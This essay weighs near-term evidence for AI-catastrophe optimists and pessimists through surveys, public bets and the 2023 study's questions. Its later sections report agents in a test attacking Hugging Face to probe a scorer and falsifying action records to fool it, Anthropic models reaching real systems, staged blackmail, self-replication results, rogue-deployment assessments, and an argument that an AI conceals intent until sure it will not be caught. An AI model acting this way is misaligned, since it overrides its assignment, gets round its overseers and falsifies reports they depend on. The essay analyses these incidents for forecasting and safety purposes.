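LEAP's most informative near-term question may be how fast AI advances by 2030. In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years.

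| Catastrophe by | After slow progress | After rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference for 2100 is about 2.4 bits. This is large compared with the effect of most questions in the 2023 study, although these scenarios are far apart and leave out everything between them. In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that rapid progress would raise the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed so many people.

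This makes the speed of progress a plausible crux for both sides, but it would be a good test between them only if they disagreed about how likely rapid progress is.

An early LEAP question about similar scenarios was also easy to misinterpret. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question asked what panel members would later judge to have happened, but the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might expect a much larger or smaller share of the panel to recognise it if it happens. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The critique recommends asking for the probability directly and using separate questions to score people's accuracy.

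The institute's accounts of the spring and summer surveys compare experts, superforecasters and the public, but don't break down near-term forecasts by people's own estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Similar medians for experts and superforecasters don't show whether optimists and pessimists agree, because each group contains both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's working paper on the surveys, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts, which such a breakdown might help explain, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Since many of the same people answer successive surveys, the institute could sort their earlier forecasts by the risk estimates they gave in 2026 and see whether the most and least worried had expected different things.

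## Public wagers and joint statements between opponents

A few optimists and pessimists have bet against each other publicly under their own names. Their views on AI are mostly on record, so readers can match each forecast to a person and their views, which they can't do with the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters. Some of the bets are about human extinction, but most are about what AI will be able to do by a certain year, and people who share the same fears can disagree about that.

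### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, avoided this problem in January 2017 by paying first. Caplan (2017) announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can use in the meantime. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

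Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms, which Caplan reprinted in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone in control of an AI uses it to end the world on purpose, but not if someone just builds an AI and turns it loose.

Caplan thought of this mainly as a bet on interest rates. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and he doubted that he could earn as much elsewhere. Taking the bet doesn't show what probability Yudkowsky assigned to doom, because a loan could have been better for him at any probability. With a $100 loan at 4% above inflation, for example, he would owe $167 instead of $200 if the world survived, and nothing under either arrangement if it ended.

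Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has taken two similar bets on much steeper terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger one, which runs to the end of 2027. Vasco Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000, and Colbourn will pay twice that in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 on the same terms he had given Yudkowsky, and that nobody else had accepted the offer in the years between.

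Grilo noted that shares had historically returned about 5% a year after inflation, so his money would have grown by a fifth if he had invested it in shares instead. To do better than that, he needed at least a 60% chance of being repaid. The last column of the table shows his calculation for all three bets.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if the world survives | Term | Yearly return | Chance of repayment needed |
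|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 94% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 60% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | Over 19% | About 60% |

Colbourn estimated a roughly 50% chance that doom would come before he had to repay, so the deal with Grilo was reasonable by his own estimate. Readers told him that even an expensive loan would probably have cost him only €15,000. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that he mainly wanted to show he was serious about the danger. The bet is good evidence that he was, but it is little help in estimating his exact probability.

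All three bets were still open in December 2026. If humanity survives 2027, that will be one bit of evidence for Grilo's estimate of one in ten million a year over Colbourn's 50%. But a pessimist who expects the catastrophe in the 2040s also expects humanity to survive 2027. Because the bets depend on both the level of danger and its timing, survival would mostly be evidence against people who expect catastrophe very soon.

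### The 2022 bet against short timelines

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong gave more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded by listing seven milestones and offering to bet at even odds that no more than one would occur by 1 January 2026. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a person can.) They also offered a version for 2030 at three to one in their favour. One reader, Tomás B., took the 2026 bet for $500 a side, and another, Nathan Helm-Burger, put up $1,500 against the pair's $500 on the 2030 bet.

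| Milestone | Barnett's view less than a year later | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing alone scores 25% | Reached on average, harder to confirm for every subject |
| A training run costing $1 billion or using 10³⁰ operations | Existing trends pointed to it | Probable, but companies rarely publish the cost |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Reached |
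| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a coding test | Wrong programs could pass the test | Reached |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Easier than he had assumed | Reached in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at near-human speed | Probably still a good prediction | Not reached |
| A Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many human drivers manage it | Not reached |

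The last two entries rely on a reader who rechecked the list after the test and mathematics milestones had been met and found both physical milestones still unmet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded before two milestones had been met beyond dispute, though MATH and the Olympiad would have settled the bet before 2026 anyway.

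Barnett thought the loss showed mostly that he had chosen his tests badly. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard, and on a record score of 6.9%. When a Google model scored over 50%, he read the problems himself and found many simple. He also learned that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a small model even then. Still, over about two years, his median date for AI radically transforming human life moved from around 2070 to 2047.

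The offer was also a poor match for the claim it answered. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to accept, because the 2026 bet favoured only people who were more than 50% sure of at least two milestones, and the 2030 bet only people who were more than 75% sure. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

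The bet was about capability. Barnett picked benchmarks because he thought believers in fast and slow takeoff would both expect AI to pass them before it became transformative. That made the terms fair to both sides but also meant the result couldn't support either view. He still saw "a huge gap" between good test scores and a large effect on the economy.

### Marcus against Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

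The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Even if AI manages the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of those last four to win.

At these odds, Brundage had to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth making. Marcus asked readers not to infer his own probability from the odds, so nobody can calculate how strongly the result will favor one man's view over the other's. As a rough substitute for Marcus's probability, we can use early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which gave Brundage 17%. On a logarithmic score, Brundage's 91% would beat those forecasts by 2.4 bits if he won and trail them by 3.2 if he didn't. Few public bets on AI have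 involved forecasts this far apart.

Marcus was ahead at the end of 2025. He had forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by then, and *2025 in AI predictions* marked him correct, crediting AI with perhaps the reading task. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still put the number solved at "approximately zero". That figure already looks too low, because AI systems proved several long-open conjectures that autumn, some with computer-checked proofs. These results bear on both the proof task and the discovery task.

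A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the bet, so those results don't settle it. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it, provided that about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work would be enough. They must also decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book. The mathematics task has changed since the bet began, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. AI must now translate proofs from 20 papers without a failure, and the papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them.

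The bet is about timelines and capability, and its two sides don't match optimism and pessimism about catastrophe. Brundage expects fast progress and thinks there should be "brakes" on it. Marcus worries about technical progress outrunning work on giving AI human values. One of the bet's tasks, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, closely resembles a question in the 2023 study, and optimists and pessimists gave almost the same forecast on that question.

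### The joint statement of November 2025

Two widely read accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. That July, supporters of both views spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to find none and wrote up their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

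The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think it will probably not arrive before 2029, and that until it does, AI will behave like a normal technology. They think AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expect the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries independently. Results in mathematics from autumn 2026 have already contradicted the last of these expectations.

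The agreement is looser than it sounds because much of it concerns what is possible. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both sign a statement that it may happen. "Probably not before 2029" also covers a wide range of probabilities. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and agreed with this point "only barely". Suppose, for illustration, that the one with the earliest date gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 2%. Its arrival by then would provide over four bits of evidence for the first forecast, and its absence would provide 0.7 bits for the second. That could be a better bet than Olympiad gold was, even though both sides would say "probably not before 2029".

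Their sharpest disagreement is about what happens when AI can do AI research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

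All the signatories think that alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems, but they also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards to help manage the consequences of unsolved alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that those safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make strong AGI without alignment far more dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and they have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both events might come too late to serve as a warning. Partial automation of research would be visible sooner, but both sides expect it to speed up progress only moderately, since the work that people still do would become the bottleneck. The signatories said they were developing metrics that could tell the two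 futures apart earlier, but the statement names none. One reader commented below it to ask what evidence from the next two or three years could do so.

### One reader's predictions for 2026

In 2021, after Christiano and Yudkowsky had failed to agree on bets, a reader of their exchange asked others for predictions that would resolve by about 2026 and that people in the other camp would reject. One respondent, who leaned towards Christiano, made seven predictions, five of which are clear enough to grade at least in part.

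| Prediction for 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI does at least half of the programming that people did in 2019 | Plausible, but nobody measures that share |
| Humanoid household robots are on sale, but limited and rare | Right |
| 10% to 70% of American car trips are self-driving | Wrong |
| Chatbots regularly pass Turing tests and keep a memory over time, but are otherwise about as competent as GPT-3 | Right about memory, far too low on competence |
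| A reputable institution credits AI with at least 0.5% of national or world output | Right, but true before 2021 |

The robot company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025. Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use is even 1% as productive as a person, so "limited" was right too. The driving prediction failed badly, because Waymo's cars and self-driving Teslas together make only a small fraction of American trips. Whether the Turing test prediction came true depends on the judge and the time allowed. Its author later specified at least 30 minutes with a competent judge, a much harder test than a short chat.

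A second reader offered to bet against four of the seven, but backed out of the one about robots after realising that a flashy but useless machine would satisfy it. The reader also pointed out that the accounting firm PwC had already attributed $2 trillion of 2018 world output to AI, which was over 2% of the total and four times the predicted threshold. The two readers actually disagreed about how quickly people would adopt AI. Neither connected any of the predictions to the chance of extinction, although the request was for predictions that separated Christiano's camp from Yudkowsky's.

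### Why such bets are hard to arrange

An optimist who pays in advance has to trust a pessimist who doesn't expect to be around to repay. Colbourn considered setting money aside as security, but readers objected that if he had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would do better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own instead of betting. Without security, Grilo had to rely on Colbourn's honesty. One would-be bettor asked about using a house as a guarantee, but Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

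Nobody can gain reputation from the bet before it is settled. Caplan can say he was right if the world survives until 2030, but if it doesn't, nobody will be left to give Yudkowsky credit. Money might also become useless to a pessimist before the catastrophe happens, if there comes a point when nobody can prevent it.

Long bets tie up money for small returns. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a $1,500 stake over almost eight years, or 3.8% a year, and a reader noted that an index fund could be expected to return more. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts as an alternative. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* records a $5,000 bet on dramatic economic change that runs to the end of 2044. Caplan, one of the two bettors, is also the judge of whether such a change plausibly occurred.

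The wording of a bet causes trouble even between people who trust each other. When Britain announced a £900 million supercomputer, a reader told Barnett that he was about to lose, and Barnett explained that the bet required a billion dollars to be spent on a single training run. Another reader proposed calling off the bet if the big laboratories deliberately slowed down, but wasn't sure, when asked, whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before its release.

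In August 2026 five people made a bet whose terms avoid many of these disputes. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% chance of such growth. Measuring from the previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession, the problem that Yudkowsky had raised about growth bets in 2021. The terms name the official data series, adjust the stakes for inflation and count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. The bet doesn't require anyone to set money aside.

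The threshold resembles the one in the 2023 study's growth question, on which the two sides' forecasts didn't overlap, but the new bet resolves decades earlier. If the growth happens, the winners may value the money less, because they will probably be richer. The terms also don't cover how either side thinks such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, and in 2023 even the pessimists disagreed among themselves about that.

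## Model misbehaviour as a test, and how the 2023 questions stand

Most public bets on AI are about what it can do, but in the 2023 study the two sides disagreed more about what it would do unasked, such as copying itself, gathering resources or evading control. Those questions run until 2030, so the absence of such an event by December 2026 doesn't yet count against either side. However, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in 2026, so both sides now have incidents to argue about as well as theory.

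The table shows where six of the questions stand, based on the full wording Rosenberg and colleagues published. The last column gives the evidence a yes would provide about whose forecasts were better, calculated from each side's median.

| Event by 2030 | Status in December 2026 | Forecasts favoured by a yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | A proof exists, and a panel must confirm AI's part in it | Optimists', by 1 bit |
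| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Open, with the least evidence on shutdown | Pessimists', by 4.6 bits |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | Open, though AI has shown the behaviour | Pessimists', by 2.6 bits |
| A leading AI shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | Open | Pessimists', by 1.6 bits |
| Researchers publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | Unclear, because nobody was named to judge | Pessimists', by 2.2 bits |
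| The American government requires testing of AI before release | No such rule in force | Pessimists', by 3 bits |

### A famous problem in mathematics

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's list of 1900, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is on both lists, and a proof of it made with AI appeared in November 2026. The question resolves as yes only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI.

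The optimists' median forecast that AI would solve such a problem was 20% and the pessimists' was 10%, so the proof is one bit of evidence that the optimists were better forecasters of mathematics. It is very weak evidence about catastrophe. The median optimist wouldn't have changed their estimate of that risk either way. The pessimists' median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, so if the proof changed their view at all, it should have reassured them slightly. Few events before 2030 could be a clearer sign of AI's power, but both sides already expected very powerful AI this century.

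### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the text of the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

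About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the research model to misbehave. The misbehaviour seems to have begun because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible by the permitted means. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

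Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified records of an agent's actions, made to test a method for fooling the scorer. These efforts were unnecessary because OpenAI wasn't running the check the agents were trying to get around. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed.

METR's account has some unusual weaknesses. Its investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The copies made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the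 two things optimists and pessimists would most like to know.

### Replication, resources and shutdown

The evaluators' question, the strongest convergent crux in the 2023 study, requires METR or a group with similar aims to conclude that leading models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence can come from real conditions or close simulations, and the evaluating group sets the standard.

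The evidence on copying has grown quickly. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover the parts of replication. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though the models succeeded at many of the parts. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether models could install a working copy of an AI system on vulnerable machines. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 81%. A successful copy could then make further copies.

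The Anthropic models were copying Qwen, an open model whose files anyone can download. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own files from the company that runs it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, 2025) add that earlier studies mostly told agents to replicate, so they could have missed whether agents would do it unprompted. This limitation doesn't affect the 2023 question, which is only about ability, but it matters to an optimist who doubts that AI would have any reason to copy itself.

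The July attack is good evidence that agents can acquire resources. They used login details they had found online and ran programs on computing capacity somebody else had rented. METR described these actions without assessing them against the 2023 criteria.

The evidence is thinnest on whether models resist shutdown. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security measures. A deployment that ends once the company looks for it doesn't meet the 2023 wording.

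METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The July attack didn't clearly test that prediction. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read support Hugging Face's account. Many of the agents' runs had ended together the day before, for reasons METR doesn't know.

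The attack went further than the 2023 question required in one respect, because the agents left their test and broke into a real company. James, one of the optimists, had discounted a yes answer partly because the question didn't require that. Someone who shares his view could reasonably take the attack more seriously than a formal finding of all three abilities in a laboratory, even though the question remains open.

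### A costly system disabled after seeking power

Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behaviour". If done autonomously, the behaviours that count include hacking, taking large amounts of computing power and getting around a developer's attempts to restrict the AI. The July agents seem to qualify, although a strict judge might object that OpenAI had set them a hacking test.

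It is less clear whether a developer has tried to disable such a system. METR wrote in August that the research model behind most of the attack wasn't available even to OpenAI's researchers, but it gave no reason. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports pauses in training and slower releases at both companies, but says neither company is stopping. A pause in training leaves the existing model intact. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* mentions that Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, but doesn't mention any power-seeking by that model.

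The wording may make the question easier to satisfy than intended. It requires the developer to act after the AI seeks power, but not necessarily because of it. If OpenAI retired the research model next year to save money, someone could argue for a yes. The median optimist would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2% after a yes, and a yes on those grounds should raise it even less.

A separate question required a demonstration that a large, leading model could deceive human experts for a sustained period. The falsified transcripts don't meet that standard, because METR found that the agents were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two incidents that come closer. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and created an account that looked like its administrator's. In the other, agents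 invented human identities during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Both involved deceiving people, but neither was a sustained deception of experts.

### Demonstrations of instrumental convergence

The four peer-reviewed examples must come from different domains, and the AI models must pursue convergent sub-goals independently. There are many candidates. Researchers at Anthropic placed models in staged scenarios and found that some would take harmful actions involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Later case studies describe agents altering records and hiding a change to a program.

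The blackmail is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. Anthropic now attributes it largely to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Under the theory, an AI would try to preserve itself whatever it had read. A model that imitates the villains in its training text could be just as dangerous, but its behaviour doesn't show that the theory is right.

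This explanation is also awkward for some optimists. One argued in 2023 that AI would absorb human values because people would train it on human writing. If Anthropic is right, its models also learned to blackmail from human writing.

The July attack fits the theory better. The agents had been told to pass a test, and they sought access, information and allies because these would help them pass. But the agents came from one company's experiments, nearly all were copies of one model, and they were in constant contact, so they can hardly count as independent examples from different domains. METR's report and Anthropic's posts are also not peer-reviewed papers. Four suitable papers may exist already, but the question has no designated judge.

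### Required testing

As of December 2026, no federal regulation required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Claude acted improperly on government websites, but that is not a requirement to test them. With four years left, the pessimists' much higher forecast could still prove more accurate.

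Outside testing therefore depends on the companies' consent, which also affects the question about replication. METR can reach conclusions only about models that companies let it examine. In its spring exercise, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Anthropic could have vetoed the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* treats the fact that no federal rule requires independent assessment as part of the danger.

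### How pessimists read the incidents

Some pessimists made relevant predictions before any of this happened. During the 2023 study, Stella argued that even a system with limited goals can have reasons to pursue the usual sub-goals, and that it is hard to design one that doesn't. The July agents had very limited goals, with one task each to pass, and hundreds of them ended up attacking another company.

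Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers about AI risk, takes METR's spring assessment as a similar warning. In his summary, METR found that models could start small rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute". In its own summary, METR claims only that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity.

Some of the recent alarm is about the speed of AI progress rather than misbehaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) writes "We are running out of time" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), mainly because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

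### How optimists read them

On the milder reading, Anthropic's models were doing an assigned exercise and had been misinformed about where they were. In July Anthropic disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic explained in September that it had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

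The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* accepts part of that defence. It reports Anthropic's statement that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. But one model, Mythos 5, kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it wasn't, a tendency Anthropic called recklessness. An optimist can reply that engineers know how to reduce recklessness, and that it is far from a wish for power. A pessimist's concern doesn't depend on such a wish, because a more capable AI that disregards harm while finishing a task could do great damage.

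The artificial setting also explains less of the later misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from ordinary work inside the company as well as from tests. Among other things, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it had disclosed earlier.

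Both the optimists and most pessimists expected limited harm. The pessimists' median forecast for a major AI disaster by 2030 was only 17%, against the optimists' 3%, and nothing described here came close to one. If 2030 passes without such a disaster, that will provide only about 0.2 bits of evidence favouring the optimists' forecast over the pessimists'.

A stronger argument for optimism is that companies found these problems and are fixing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests run with its own containment tools and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems.

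However, the discoveries came late. Anthropic reviewed its old test runs only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's repairs also failed. In early July the company paused some tests because agents had gained control of an internal system, and it replaced that system with a fresh copy. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages through the new copy.

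The 2023 optimists also made predictions, with mixed results. Dean thought AI short of superintelligence would be bad at deceiving people and get caught, and that deception would make it perform worse. The July agents resemble that description. They wasted days on a check that didn't exist, several crashed their own systems while learning to falsify records, and investigators later found the falsifications. Gus expected that if AI showed instrumental convergence, people would not trust it to act on its own. But companies have kept expanding their use of agents.

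Moody objects to the word "rogue" because he thinks it is unhelpful to describe software as if it were a person. The Senate subcommittee that heard from METR's president in September used the word in its hearing's title. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter asked that policymakers have reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

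### Low risk and early warnings

People who take the incidents seriously can still think the present danger is small. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting autonomously in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 don't contradict that judgement, because it concerned earlier models and allowed for misbehaviour that didn't lead to catastrophe.

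A year later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The review was about AI speeding up AI research, so it isn't an assessment of the hacking.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. The investigation may produce more informative evidence about the hacking. The bad behaviour should become rare once tests use tasks that can be completed and instructions that are accurate, if the milder reading is right, but if Stella's argument is right, it should return in new forms whenever breaking a rule would help an agent finish its task.

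## Why the two sides' near-term forecasts so often agree

The searches for near-term tests ran into two problems. Sometimes optimists and pessimists made the same predictions, and sometimes they made different ones but expected to learn little from the results. The table compares the searches.

| Search | Where forecasts were close | Where they differed | Whose estimate of catastrophe the outcomes would change |
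|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Most AI progress before takeoff | World growth, speed of takeoff | Neither man said |
| 2022 tournament | Most of the 45 short-range questions | Growth, date of advanced AI | Nobody asked |
| 2023 study | Coding, mathematics, public opinion | AI acting against its developers' wishes | Usually one side's or neither's |
| Conditional trees | An AI arms race, a strict Turing test | Deceptive AI, AI that shuts people out of public life | Mostly the optimists' |
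| LEAP surveys | Experts and superforecasters on most questions | Experts and the public | Both sides', if progress is very fast |
| Public bets | Bettors look for differences | Dates for particular abilities | Bettors rarely said |

Seven explanations have some support. Some of them explain why forecasts match, and others explain why a result would persuade hardly anyone.

### Both sides extend the same trends

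Forecasters who have no particular reason to expect a trend to break will extend it. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would do this for the next few years, and in the 2022 tournament, extending trends did better than the typical participant. People who use the same method on the same data will make similar forecasts, even if they disagree about the end of the century.

Optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same data. *Why They Disagree*, which analysed the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that opposing speakers rarely disagreed about current facts.

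Even when people expect different rates of progress, their forecasts may take years to diverge noticeably. Suppose an optimist expects some measure of AI ability to double every year and a pessimist expects it to double every nine months. After one year, the pessimist's forecast is only 26% higher. Most people's uncertainty about next year's figure is larger than that, so the result would do little to show which view is right. The two forecasts take six years to differ by a factor of four.

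Shared trends can't explain all of the agreement. In 2023 both sides put the chance of a solution to alignment at 5%, although there was no trend to extend. Shared trends also don't guarantee agreement. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had seen the same benchmark scores, but the experts thought the high scores that followed were two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two sides' forecasts of world economic growth are also far apart, even though it has one of the longest records of any trend, because optimists extend that record and pessimists expect it to break. Shared trends best explain agreement over short periods in which nobody expects a break.

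### The theories differ about AI that does not exist yet

Some pessimists expect very little to look unusual until AI is strong enough to take over. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky expected the world economy to grow at its usual pace until that point.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about behaviour. In his view, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing harmful, because it would expect to be caught. An AI that is certain it can hide everything will act, and it might appear only two hours later. A weaker system that partly understood its situation would avoid whatever its operators objected to, and they would probably congratulate themselves on having built a good AI. He compared this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did not have to follow a smaller attack of the same kind.

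If that is right, good behaviour today is almost no evidence for either view. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 98% chance that nobody will catch an AI plotting against its operators in a given year, and a pessimist thinks there is a 95% chance. A year without such a discovery would provide less than 0.05 bits of evidence for the optimist's view, and 20 such years would provide less than one bit.

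Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's view "predicts crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand", so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. He thought it ought to predict that AI would jump quickly to superhuman ability in many fields, and that some applications would go from worthless to hugely valuable. Yudkowsky had much the same complaint about Christiano's view. He thought the early events it required could happen in many ways without leading to the gradual takeoff it predicted.

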